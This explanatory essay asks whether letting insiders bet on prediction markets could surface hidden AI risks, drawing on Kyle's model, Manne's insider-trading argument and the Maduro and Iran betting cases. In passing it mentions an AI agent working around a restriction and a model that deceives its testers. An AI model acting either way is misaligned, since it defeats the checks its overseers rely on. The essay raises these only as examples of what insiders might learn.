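# Letting Insiders Bet: Could Prediction Markets Reveal Hidden AI Risks?

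## What informed betting is, and the argument for allowing it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. They use these markets to bet on elections, interest rates, wars, album releases and, above all, sport. Sport makes up more than 85% of the trading on Kalshi, a leading American exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In a proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these contracts in the United States, put trading on its registered exchanges at more than $25 billion for 2025.

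Some traders know things that others cannot. In April 2026 the Justice Department charged a US soldier with using classified intelligence to bet that the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro would be captured, in an operation the soldier had helped plan (Roytburg, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, 2026). Exchanges and prosecutors treat such bets as cheating. Some economists, most prominently Robin Hanson of George Mason University, reply that prediction markets need insiders because they make prices more accurate.

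Informed betting is betting by insiders based on non-public information. People inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems may learn of a danger well before anyone outside does. If they could bet on it, their bets would move a public price, and the public would get an early warning without any one person having to come forward.

### A contract at 8 cents

People on a prediction market trade event contracts, which usually pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose an exchange lists the contract "Will a leading AI company publicly confirm, before the end of 2028, that an outsider stole the weights of one of its unreleased models?" The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The contract trades at 8 cents.

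A buyer pays 8 cents. If a company confirms such a theft by the deadline, the buyer collects $1, a profit of 92 cents; if not, the buyer loses the 8 cents. The seller takes the opposite position, gaining 8 cents or losing 92. On most exchanges, the seller does this by buying a "No" contract for 92 cents.

A trader who thinks the event has probability *p* expects the contract to pay *p* dollars on average, so buying it yields an expected profit of *p* − 0.08 and selling it yields 0.08 − *p*. The trader therefore has a reason to buy if *p* is above 8% and to sell if it is below. Purchases use up the cheapest offers and push the price up, while sales push it down. The price settles where the two balance, which is why people read 8 cents as a probability of about 8%.

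Then an insider enters the market who works in security at one of the companies and knows that a theft has already taken place. She does not know whether her employer will admit it before the deadline, but she puts the chance at 60%. Each 8-cent contract is therefore worth 60 cents to her, an expected profit of 52 cents. She would still expect to profit if she bought at 20 cents, or at 40. If she has enough money and others keep selling, the price climbs towards 60 cents. This is price discovery, the process by which trading moves information into a price. Others still don't know about the theft, and can see only that somebody is paying far more for the contract than anyone did last week.

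A contract's price only roughly matches the probability of the event. The Congressional Research Service limits this match to liquid markets, where people can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much. North Carolina State University's explainer *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* adds that prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and the frictions of trading. An insurer that would lose heavily from a theft might pay 12 cents for a contract it believes is worth 8, to have the cover. Amateurs who buy a contract because others are buying it can also move its price away from a careful estimate of the probability.

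A long wait for settlement can also distort prices, which matters most for the sort of danger at issue here. Someone who sells the contract at 8 cents ties up 92 cents for two years. Invested elsewhere at 4% a year, that money would grow to about 99.5 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, selling makes sense only to someone who puts the chance of a confirmed theft below roughly 0.5%. A trader who believes the chance is 2% will think 8 cents is too high but still not sell. Low prices on distant events can therefore be well above what most traders believe, and a jump from 8 cents to 40 is more informative than the original price.

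### Insiders and what they learn first

An insider is someone who has non-public information through a job, a contract or another position of trust. At an AI company, that includes researchers and security engineers, as well as outside testers, lawyers, board members and some staff at the firms that supply the computing. Information is non-public until it has been released to the general public. Conclusions that an outsider could reach from open material don't count as inside information, even if few people make the effort. The NC State explainer gives the example of hedge funds that use satellite pictures of car parks to predict a retailer's sales. Similarly, someone who infers from job adverts that an AI company is about to train a bigger model is doing research, while the engineer running the training has inside knowledge.

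US law forbids trading on such knowledge only when it involves a breach of duty. The usual charge on prediction markets is misappropriation, which means trading on information in breach of a duty owed to its source. The exchanges' own rules can go further. Kalshi's *Insider Trading Prohibitions* covers three groups: people with access to material non-public information (the kind that would affect a decision to trade), employees and affiliates of the organisation whose data decide the contract, and anyone with direct or indirect influence over the outcome. In the stolen-weights contract, the security engineer falls in the first group. If the exchange relies on her company's announcement to decide who gets paid, she is arguably in the second as well, and the executives who would make the announcement are in the third. Roytburg reports that Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have also barred people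 from trading on contracts tied to their employers. Allowing informed betting at AI companies would therefore mean reversing the exchanges' current direction.

The argument for letting insiders bet rests on what they know. Companies test and use their models internally before selling them, so insiders know what unreleased models can do. They also know the results of dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The company largely decides how much of the results to publish. Security staff are the first to hear of break-ins, and the people who operate models hear of incidents that no customer noticed, such as an AI agent working around a restriction. Managers have internal forecasts of when the next model will be ready, how strong it will be, and how much of the company's own research it might take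 over.

So far the known bets have mostly been about release dates, the least alarming of these items. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, which it did on 11 December. Release dates suit a market very well because they resolve within days and nobody can dispute them, neither of which is true of a worrying test result.

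### Eight premises

For an insider's bet to end in a useful warning, eight things have to be true.

1. **Insiders know of dangers that the public does not.** LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that catastrophic risks could emerge long before a model's release, and *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, calls employees the first and potentially the only people placed to spot them. All three are arguing for whistleblowing, and what they establish is that staff are well placed to see a danger. Staff can also miss one, or disagree about what they have seen.

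2. **They would bet if allowed.** Roytburg notes that the whole economic model depends on this, and that without it a market is no faster or better than news outlets or polls. Permission from an exchange would not settle the matter, since an employer has its own sanctions: OpenAI fired an employee over prediction-market bets, according to a Wired report that Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays.

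3. **Their bets would move a public price.** Somebody has to take the other side. In a market with little money in it, the insider can earn only a small sum, and outsiders will find it hard to tell her purchase from noise. In a very large market a bet she can afford may leave no mark.

4. **A contract exists that the danger would settle and that is worth buying.** Settlement is the ruling on whether the event happened, and the payment that follows. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay about forecasting AI's economic effects, sets four tests for a workable contract: anyone can check the outcome, the data behind it will keep appearing in the same form, the quantity is too big for a trader to shift, and enough people care to trade it. The essay rules out, under the second test, anything that depends on a single company's voluntary disclosure. The stolen-weights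 contract comes close to failing on exactly that ground, as would many contracts on what happens inside AI companies.

5. **Nobody would distort the price.** Price manipulation is trading in order to make a price misleading. A company worried about its reputation, or about a regulator, might think it cheap to keep selling a contract that says it has a problem.

6. **The bets would not make the danger likelier.** Outcome manipulation means changing the event itself in order to win a bet on it. A security engineer who holds a large "Yes" position on a theft has a reason to leave a door unlocked. A milder version may be commoner: she has a reason to keep quiet until she has finished buying.

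7. **The law can permit it.** Insiders who sign confidentiality agreements owe a duty to their employer, and a bet that breaks it is the standard case of misappropriation. A lawful scheme needs either the employer's consent or a change in the rules.

8. **Someone would read the price and act in time.** A price moves no faster than the people who could do something about it. They have to notice it, believe it, and have some power to use.

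None of these eight premises is outlandish on its own, but together they are a lot to assume. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold about 17% of the time; at 90% each, the figure is 43%. This calculation is only an illustration, since the premises are far from independent and some of them conflict. More money in the market gives insiders a better reason to bet, but it also raises the reward for causing the event. Anonymous accounts protect an employee from her employer, but they protect a manipulator just as well.

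The eight premises also don't all need to hold to the same degree. A market that caught one hidden danger in five would still be worth having if its drawbacks were small, because it should be compared with what the public would otherwise learn from journalists, whistleblowers and the companies themselves. The premise about whether betting makes the danger more likely has to hold much more strictly, because a single sabotaged safeguard could outweigh many early warnings.

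### Who has made the argument for AI

The most direct statement of the argument is *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. The post proposes that markets could keep the public, civil society and policymakers aware of what is happening inside the AI labs, because markets pool public information well and draw private information out of insiders. It suggests subsidizing the markets that matter most.

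The post cites the replacement of Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in 2024 as evidence that people act on prices, treating the decision as based partly on movements in prediction markets. This is weak evidence because Biden withdrew after a televised debate that millions of people watched, so traders and politicians may have been responding to the same performance. The price also didn't reflect secret information from insiders.

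The author acknowledges some difficulties. Some information is dangerous to leak, and a market that rewards leaks will reward harmful ones as well as useful ones. People may also behave worse if they expect exposure. The post does not explain how, but a company whose staff can profit from its test results might, for example, show them to fewer staff or run fewer tests. That would weaken the first premise, since insiders can bet only on what their employers let them find out.

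Another worry is that prices may not reflect the risk of the worst outcomes. Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out if humanity dies, so a "Yes" is worthless even to someone certain that it will happen, and the price would stay near zero however great the danger. Less extreme expectations can also distort prices. A trader who thinks advanced AI will bring enormous returns on other investments, or that governments will seize private wealth, has little use for a contract that pays a dollar in five years. The usual way around this is to bet on a proxy, a smaller, checkable event that tends to come before a catastrophe or accompany it.

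The post also raises the questions of where the liquidity will come from and whether such markets would concentrate wealth further inside the labs, whose staff have better information and better AI trading tools. The wealth concern is uncomfortable because insiders' winnings are the payment for the warning, and unless a sponsor covers the losses, the money comes from people who guessed wrong because they were not told what the insiders knew.

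Some arguments for AI markets don't depend on insiders. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* asks AI labs, big technology companies and philanthropists to fund contracts on employment, wages and AI capabilities, so that students, firms and governments can plan. An earlier LessWrong post, *Proposal*, sought $55,000 to reward traders for keeping ten AI markets on Polymarket active for six months. Its author disclosed trading there and standing to gain. A commenter asked why better prediction should improve outcomes at all, when it might just as easily help whoever has the most pressing short-term use for the information. *How AI will save prediction markets* identifies free riding as an obstacle to funding. Anyone can read a public price without having paid towards it, so each possible sponsor has a reason to wait for another to pay.

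## Why insider trading might make prices more accurate

The idea that an insider's bets add her knowledge to a public price began as an argument about company shares. Henry Manne, an American law professor, made it in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*, two years before the court ruling that led to the modern American ban. Other legal scholars were furious, according to *Insider Trading* (1998), Bainbridge's survey of the debate. Bainbridge concluded that neither side had won outright but that the case for regulation was probably ahead.

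### Manne's $50 share

Manne imagined a company whose shares sell at $50 but would sell at $60 if the public knew what the company has learned. The company has a good reason to keep quiet, perhaps because it wants to buy the land around a mine before the neighbours find out what lies under it. If nobody trades on the secret, the price stays at $50 until the announcement and then jumps to $60. If insiders trade, their buying gradually pushes the price part of the way to $60, and the announcement closes the gap. Anyone who trades in the meantime gets a price closer to what the shares are worth. The company still keeps its secret, because outsiders can tell from the rising price that there is news but not what it is.

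Manne saw insider trading as a compromise. If companies had to publish every discovery at once, prices would be accurate, but companies would have less reason to look for ore or invent drugs. If they keep their discoveries secret, they keep the reward, but the price stays wrong. Insider trading lets the price improve while the details stay private. Similarly, an AI company may have a defensible reason for not publishing how a model helps with a cyberattack, and the price of a prediction market contract could rise without revealing the method.

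The usual example is Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company that found an enormous mineral deposit in Canada in the 1960s. Its shares traded at about $18 when it made the discovery, and its insiders began buying almost immediately. The price had passed $31 by the time the company disclosed the find four months later, and was about $58 a month after that. So about a third of the eventual rise came before the announcement. Bainbridge treats this as anecdotal evidence, which seems right, since rumours and ordinary good news could account for some of the early rise. Even if insider trading caused all of it, people watching the price would have had months of notice that something was going on but would still have badly underestimated it.

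In this debate, the "correct" price is the one the market would set if everyone had all the information. Uneasy Money's *Henry Manne and the Dubious Case for Insider Trading* (2018) questions whether reaching that price sooner is worth much. It also objects to Manne's claim that insider trading does no direct harm to the people on the other side of the trade, because he assumes that conclusion by counting only theft and fraud as direct harm. The first objection matters more here. If a share reaches $60 in March instead of April, the main effect may be that some people get richer at the expense of others. An early warning about a stolen AI model is likewise no more valuable than that unless someone acts differently because of it.

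Manne conceded that the effect on prices was not a strong argument against a ban, and relied more on a claim about pay. A company can't easily write a contract that rewards an employee for a discovery, because nobody knows beforehand what the discovery will be or what it will be worth. With trading profits, the discoverer earns more the more the news changes the price. Manne returned to this argument in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Truth on the Market's *Manne on insider trading as compensation* (2011), and held that stock and stock options don't serve the same purpose.

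The trouble with insider trading as a pay scheme is that it rewards anyone who knows about a discovery, including a lawyer who only drafted the announcement. An executive who can bet on a fall in the share price can also earn as much from a disaster as from a triumph, which shareholders have good reason to dislike. For warnings about AI, though, the purpose is to pay for bad news. A tester who spends a month establishing that a model can help someone make a weapon has produced the information that outsiders lack, and few employers pay bonuses for it. But the market would also pay an employee who had caused the problem.

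### How much of a secret reaches the price

Manne's example doesn't show how far insiders would move the price. Kyle (1985) answered this in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* with a model that economists still use as a starting point. The model has three kinds of trader. One insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Random traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers take the other side of whatever orders arrive, so that others always have someone to trade with.

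In the simplest version there is one round of trading. The insider and the random traders place their orders at the same time, and the market makers see only net demand, which is buy orders minus sell orders, so they can't tell whose order is whose. Because they compete with one another, they can't charge more than their best estimate of the share's value given net demand.

The result depends on two quantities. σv, the standard deviation of the share's value, measures how unsure outsiders are about what the share is worth. σu, the standard deviation of the random traders' net order, measures how much random trading there is.

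The insider's problem is that buying raises the price she pays. Suppose each extra share of net demand raises the price by an amount λ. If the share trades at p and she knows it is worth v, then buying x shares earns her x(v − p − λx) on average. This is largest when x = (v − p)/(2λ), which is half the number of shares that would push the price all the way to v. The market makers know that she will reason like this, and they choose λ so that the price is right on average for any net demand they might see. Only one value of λ fits both the insider's choice and the market makers' choice:

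λ = σv/(2σu)

Suppose σv is $10 and σu is 1,000 shares. Then λ is 10/2,000, or half a cent a share. In Manne's example, the share trades at $50 and the insider knows it is worth $60. She buys 1,000 shares, which on average moves the price to $55, and makes an average profit of $5 a share, or $5,000. This is also her average profit over everything she might have learned, which the model gives as σvσu/2. If she had bought 2,000 shares, she would on average have pushed the price to $60 and made nothing.

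On average, then, the price moves halfway to the truth. *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, a set of teaching notes on the model, derives the matching result for uncertainty, which is that the variance of the share's value falls from σv² to half that after the trade. Random trading can still hide the insider's order in any single trade. About one time in six in the example, the random traders sell more than the 1,000 shares she buys, and the price falls although she knows it should rise.

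The fraction stays at one-half when random trading increases. If σu rises to 4,000 shares, each share moves the price by an eighth of a cent, but the insider responds by buying 4,000 shares. The price still goes to $55 on average, and her profit rises to $20,000. The teaching notes describe the random trading as camouflage. *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to event contracts, where more random trading also makes each informed trade move the price less.

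The insider can scale up like this only if she has the money. If she could afford only 1,000 shares in the busier market, she would move the price by $1.25 instead of $5, at an eighth of a cent a share. A salaried engineer betting her own savings would be limited in this way, and many real insiders seem to be too. *Wealth or Stealth?* (2025) reports that the median insider accounted for 2.6% of the trading in 530 insider-trading cases prosecuted between 1995 and 2018 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American share trading. Insiders the SEC didn't catch may have traded less or hidden it better. Fear of prosecution, which Kyle's model leaves out, would also make a real insider trade less.

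The one-half applies to a lone insider with a single chance to trade. In Kyle's version with many rounds, she spreads out her purchases to avoid giving herself away, and all of her information reaches the price by the end of trading. This makes the final price accurate but is less useful as a warning, because she has no reason to hurry unless other insiders are competing with her. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) allows for several insiders who know the same thing. Its formula for price impact implies that with M insiders, the price moves M/(M + 1) of the way to the truth in a single final round. Four insiders would therefore move the $50 share to $58 on average. Together they would make $4,000, or $1,000 each, compared with $5,000 for a lone insider. A dangerous test result that a whole team has seen should affect the price faster than one that a single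 engineer knows, but each person should make much less from it.

Other traders can also help prices reflect inside information sooner. According to *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026), a small number of people who buy because the price is rising make the price more informative and cut the insider's profit. But *Insider trading in the run-up to merger announcements* (2020), in its literature review, cites Rozeff and Zaman, who concluded in 1988 that outsiders who copy insiders produce incorrect prices. Both could be right, since a few followers who respond to real information are different from a crowd that keeps buying after the price already reflects it.

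Kyle's equations assume that the true value can be any distance above or below the price, which isn't true of an event contract that pays $1 or nothing. They still give a rough guide: the security engineer who thinks the stolen-weights contract is worth 60 cents when it trades at 8 would move the price to around 34 cents. The basic idea carries over to real exchanges. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, adapted Kyle's λ to 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that informed trades move prices more in single-name markets, those about one company or person, than in broad ones. A contract on events inside one AI company would be a single-name market.

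### What prices did when insiders traded

The early evidence from share prices gave Manne little support. Bainbridge describes studies that mostly found insignificant effects, and later ones in which the market reacted fairly quickly when insiders bought but at first only slightly when they sold. Givoly and Palmon found in 1985 that prices moved strongly after insiders traded, but that the trades rarely exploited secret information, so the price moves were weak evidence that secrets were reaching the market.

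All of these studies relied mainly on the reports that officers, directors and large shareholders must file when they trade, which leave out illegal trades. In 1992, Lisa Meulbroek instead studied insider-trading cases that the SEC brought during the 1980s. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, she found that share prices moved by about 3% on average on the days when those insiders traded. Nearly half of the price rise before takeover announcements happened on those days.

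Meulbroek's study is the best direct evidence for Manne's claim about prices. However, the SEC may notice insiders because their trades moved the price, which would make the effect look bigger than it is. Meulbroek checked for this bias by dividing the cases into groups, one of which was less open to it, and found similar results in each. Insiders may also prefer to buy on days when a rumour is already circulating, in which case the rumour may cause some of the price rise. The SEC's chief economist attributed most of the price rises before takeovers to causes other than insider trading, but Bainbridge calls that conclusion debatable.

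Many of these cases involved takeovers, which are usually announced within weeks and raise the target's share price sharply. An insider who knows of a takeover can be confident about what will happen and when she will be paid. Someone who knows that a model has started to deceive its testers may have no idea when, or whether, that will become public. She has less incentive to trade heavily, and her trades should move the price less.

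Bainbridge, drawing on Gilson and Kraakman, argues that insiders' buying should itself barely move a share's price, because investors can choose among thousands of other shares with much the same risk and return. Most of the movement comes later, when other people hear a tip, notice unusual trades or follow the price. Bainbridge thinks this process is slow and sporadic enough to badly weaken Manne's argument. The objection is less forceful for event contracts. A contract on stolen weights has no close substitute, and a modest purchase can use up the standing offers and move the price when those offers total only a few hundred dollars.

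### Outsiders who stop looking

An insider's trades add information to a price, but Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty argued in 1992 that insider trading can still make prices less accurate because it discourages other people from doing research. An analyst who spends weeks studying a company hopes to profit from knowing more than the people she trades with. If she expects to trade against an insider who already knows more than she could learn, she may decide the research isn't worth her time. The market then has fewer informed traders, and the insider faces less of the competition that would push his information into the price.

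We can extend Kyle's example to show when this happens. Suppose outsiders who pay for research can discover facts accounting for 80% of the uncertainty (the variance) about a share's value, and only an insider can know the rest. As before, σv is $10 and σu is 1,000 shares. Outside researchers enter as long as each expects to earn more than the research costs.

| Cost of research | Insider trading | Outside researchers | Share of uncertainty the price removes |
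| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | banned | 2 | 53% |
| $2,000 | allowed | 0 | 50% |
| $1,000 | banned | 3 | 60% |
| $1,000 | allowed | 2 | 70% |

When research costs $2,000, the insider drives out both researchers, because even a single outsider trading against her would earn only about $1,860. The price is then slightly less accurate than under a ban. When research costs $1,000, she drives out one of three researchers, and the price becomes more accurate because her information more than makes up for the lost research. So Fishman and Hagerty's result can happen but isn't inevitable, and in this example the loss of accuracy is small.

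The most important number in this setup is the 80%, the share of what matters that outsiders can research. A lone insider removes half of the uncertainty, so if outsiders could research less than half of what matters, a ban could not produce the more accurate price. That is likely to be the case with a concealed break-in or an unpublished test result, where outsiders have almost nothing to study. It is less likely with a release date or a model's score on a public benchmark, which outsiders can estimate from open material.

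The law professors Macey and Enriques, writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), cite research that traces the accuracy of prediction market prices to roughly 3% of accounts. Those traders process public information faster than others, exploit price differences between related contracts and bet against the crowd's biases. Amateurs supply most of the volume and almost no information. Macey and Enriques use this to argue that insider trading is a smaller problem on prediction markets than on stock markets. But it also means that the markets' current accuracy depends on skilled outsiders, the group that Fishman and Hagerty expected insiders to drive away.

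### A market that raises no capital

The other main objection to insider trading is that it makes selling shares a more expensive way for companies to raise money. Investors who expect to lose to insiders will buy shares only at a lower price, which means they demand a higher return. Economists call this return the cost of equity. Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk tested the objection in 2002 using all 103 countries that had stock markets. The cost of equity did not change when a country passed a law against insider trading, but it fell significantly after the country's first prosecution. *Fraudulent agents in an artificial financial market* puts the reduction at about 5%.

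That is strong support for enforcing the ban on shares, although a country that starts prosecuting insiders may also be improving its courts and regulators in other ways. Robin Hanson accepts that some data support enforcement, but his *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) also cites research in which insider-trading rules lowered the value of firms whose managers were hardest for shareholders to control. Hanson describes a trade-off for ordinary investors. Insider trading makes prices more accurate, which helps them choose good companies, but it also makes them lose more money to better-informed traders.

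Macey and Enriques's central point in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* is that securities markets finance businesses and hold people's retirement savings, while the main social product of a prediction market is the information in its prices. On that view, Bhattacharya and Daouk's finding about the cost of capital has no direct counterpart in prediction markets. If an amateur loses $50 to an engineer who knew that a model would be late, no company has to pay more for capital. Macey and Enriques would protect informed trading because it makes prices more accurate, but would keep out contracts whose outcome traders could influence.

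Part of the objection still holds. In Kyle's example, the random traders lose the $5,000 that the insider makes, and the market makers break even. If the random traders get tired of losing and stop trading, σu falls and the insider's profit falls in proportion. At some point the profit is too small to justify risking her job. Insider trading in shares does harm by raising the cost of capital, but in event contracts the harm would be that the market loses its traders.

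Hanson's 2007 paper argues that a prediction market needs only enough trading to attract a few people with relevant information, who may come for money, the pleasure of expressing a view or the right to boast. It also claims that in every known real-world head-to-head comparison, speculative markets had been at least as accurate as the rival forecasting institution. For example, orange juice futures improved on the National Weather Service's forecasts, and the stock market did better than the official panel at identifying the company responsible for the *Challenger* shuttle disaster.

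Of these comparisons, the *Challenger* case is the closest to the sort of danger at issue here. Investors identified the company likely responsible for a technical fault before officials did. But they were reacting to a disaster that everyone had seen, and nobody had priced it in beforehand. Together, the comparisons show that markets are good at combining information. They don't isolate what insiders contributed, so they can't settle whether the markets would have done worse without insiders.

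Much of Hanson's paper is about how to let informed people trade without exploiting everyone else. The simplest proposal is to let each company decide whether its insiders may trade, which Hanson found compelling but politically infeasible. Another is to divide traders into ordinary ones and several grades of well-informed ones. Traders in a better-informed grade could trade with people below them only after announcing the specific trade, which would give ordinary traders time to adjust their offers. In a market that worked well, an hour's notice might be enough.

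Advance notice of an insider's trade could be a useful warning, because the market wouldn't have to guess whether a price jump came from a security engineer or a gambler. But the insider profits only if her order is hidden among others. If Kyle's market makers could see it separately, they could work out exactly what she knew and would move the price to $60 before selling her anything. She would then earn nothing and have no reason to trade. It would also be hard to announce her trade without giving her employer a clue about who she was. Advance notice works better for people who trade for some other reason or are paid by a sponsor for being right.

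Another proposal would let insiders make any trade that shouldn't affect the company's share price. For example, an employee could bet on whether a project will finish in June, while balancing the bet so that it implied no view on the shares. This would protect shareholders while still letting the employee reveal what she knows about the project. The proposal is harder to apply to serious dangers, because news that someone had stolen a company's most valuable model, for instance, would presumably hurt its shares.

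Hanson restated the case in 2026, as the exchanges were tightening their rules. According to Roytburg, he compared insider trading to leaks to journalists, which benefit the public even though the leaker may be breaking a promise. The comparison is useful up to a point. A reporter can ask the source for documents, leave out details that would help an attacker and explain what happened, which gives readers much more than a market price does. But an insider who can bet on a market doesn't need to find a reporter she trusts. She can also make money, which makes the bet more tempting and her motives less clear. The suspected cases that Mitts and Ofir describe in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* look more like people trying to make money than people trying to inform the public.

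A rule that depends on circumstances could fall between a complete ban and Hanson's position. Balbinder Singh Gill, who modelled insider trading on prediction markets in 2026, concludes that enforcement should be "calibrated rather than maximal". The worked example above suggests that enforcement could depend on how much outsiders can find out for themselves. A strict rule sacrifices little accuracy on contracts about release dates, because skilled outsiders already study them and insiders may discourage those outsiders from trading. It sacrifices much more on contracts about hidden incidents, because without insiders the price contains almost no information about what happened.

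CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) would instead restrict trading according to where a trader's advantage comes from. Employers could list the kinds of confidential information that staff may not trade on, and let them use their general knowledge and expertise. This is a sensible division for most businesses. But an AI company would probably put security breaches and dangerous test results at the top of its list, leaving its staff to bet mostly on things that outsiders could work out anyway.

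## What insider bets have revealed so far

The best evidence on how insiders bet comes from Polymarket contracts on military operations. Polymarket's international exchange settles its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger. Each trader appears as a wallet, an account with an address but no name. Researchers can see what each wallet bought, at what price and at what minute, and compare that with when the news came out.

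This record helps test two of the premises behind informed betting: that insiders would bet, and that their bets would move a public price. A large win is evidence only for the first. If an insider buys a contract at 7 cents and collects $1, her profit is large because the price still implied a 7% chance when she bought, so anyone reading the price then learned almost nothing of what she knew.

### The Maduro raid

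US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas early on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the army's special forces who had worked on the operation since about 8 December, bet on it through an anonymous Polymarket account. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he staked about $33,034 on 13 bets and made about $409,881. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty.

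Nearly all of the money went into one contract, which would pay out if Maduro lost power by 31 January. The table combines the purchases and prices listed in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Time | "Yes" shares Van Dyke bought | Price of "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 December, evening | 14,600 | under 13 cents |
| 1 January, evening | 73,700 | under 13 cents |
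| 2 January, morning | 90,300 | under 13 cents |
| 2 January, 8:30 to 10 PM | more than 250,000 | under 13 cents |
| 2 January, 10:42 PM | none listed | about 22 cents, for a moment |
| 3 January, 1:15 AM | none listed | under 13 cents |
| 3 January, 4:21 AM, when President Trump announced the capture | none listed | 37.5 cents |
| 3 January, 4:25 AM | none listed | 95.5 cents |

He paid about 7.4 cents a share on average. In Kyle's model, a lone insider who was nearly sure of the raid would have pushed the price past 50 cents. Van Dyke's purchases had no lasting effect of that kind. The model assumes that the insider has as much money as she needs, but Van Dyke had moved about $35,000 from his bank account, and other people kept selling him shares at around 7 cents. He may also have been unsure that the raid would happen, since The Public's Radio reported that the account placed its bet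 hours before Trump ordered the operation.

The CFTC doesn't explain why the price rose from under 13 cents at 1:15 AM to 37.5 cents at 4:21 AM. The raid took place during those early hours, so traders may have been reacting to what people in Caracas could see and hear. If insiders caused the rise, the public got about three hours' notice, and the price still implied that Maduro would probably stay.

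The ledger gave a better clue than the price. Soon after the capture, a political researcher named Tyson Brody found that an account about a week old had become the largest holder of "Yes" shares before the news broke. *An anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on Maduro’s downfall* (Schwartz, 2026) describes Brody as one of a growing group of people who watch Polymarket for unusual trades. Anyone could have seen the position growing on 2 January, but the Justice Department dates the press and social media reports of unusual trading to after the announcement. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trader was lucky or informed, and the charges came almost four months later.

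One of his smaller bets shows another difficulty in interpreting an insider's trades. He bought "Yes" on whether the US would invade Venezuela by 31 January. The contract settled as "No", but he still made money because he sold on 3 January, while the price was up. Someone who had copied his purchase and held it until settlement would have lost their whole stake, even though he had helped plan the operation.

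The Van Dyke case supports the premise that insiders will bet. Van Dyke had signed an agreement never to reveal the information. He applied to a US-regulated exchange around 24 December and contacted its support desk on three days when he couldn't open an account. He created his Polymarket account around 26 December, the first of those three days. Israeli authorities have also arrested several people on suspicion of betting on classified information. *Gamblers have made $8 million on Polymarket betting on military operations* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that one Israeli air force officer argued in his defence that the whole air force was gambling, though a defendant has an obvious reason to say that.

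These cases can't show what share of insiders would bet. Many more people must have known about the Maduro raid than those behind the few accounts researchers have singled out, and most of them presumably didn't bet. Allowing insiders to bet would raise that share by an unknown amount.

### Six wallets before the strike on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel attacked Iran. In the hours before, six newly created wallets bought "Yes" on a contract that asked whether the US would strike by that date, paying as little as 10 cents. Mitts and Ofir estimate that the six wallets made a combined profit of about $1.2 million. One of them, Magamyman, placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke and made about $553,000.

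When Magamyman started buying, just over an hour before the attack, the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Even if earlier purchases had raised the price, anyone reading it then would have thought an attack unlikely. Quartz reported that people traded more than $529 million in contracts on the timing of US strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Van Dyke had too little money to move a price that others were willing to hold down. The Iran wallets had more money, but there was also far more trading to absorb their bets.

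Neither case shows that insider bets can't move prices. Researchers and reporters find these cases by looking for large profits, and an insider makes a large profit only if the price is still far from the truth when she buys. An insider whose first purchase moved the price from 10 cents to 60 would have revealed much more to the public, but she would have earned much less and attracted less attention. To measure how often insider bets move prices, researchers also have to study traders who made smaller profits.

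### How researchers flag suspicious bets

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They gave a score to each pairing of a wallet with a market, since an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score combined five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
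- how much it earned
- how close it came to the event
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. These bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected by chance in the researchers' simulations, and made about $143 million in unusual profit. Mitts and Ofir consider that total a lower bound because they counted only purchases, left out positions under $500, and couldn't detect traders who deliberately kept their bets small. They also acknowledge that some flagged trades may be coincidences, or one half of a strategy whose other half lost money.

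The total may well include a lot of trading by people with no secrets. Profit is one of the five signals, so a high win rate is partly built into the selection. The average profit per flagged pair is only about $680. The sample contained fewer than 50,000 wallets, so there were more than four flagged pairs per wallet on average. An insider usually has a secret about one event, while a good trader can make well-timed bets on many. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, most of the 20 most suspicious trades concerned the 2024 US election, which is partly why the researchers wrote of "informed" rather than "insider" trading. More than 150 million people voted, so no trader could have known the result for certain.

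A wallet called ricosuave666 made about $155,000 when Israel struck Iran in June 2025. Its gains closely match those that Israeli authorities attribute to a person they have charged, yet its most suspicious trade ranked only 3,662nd.

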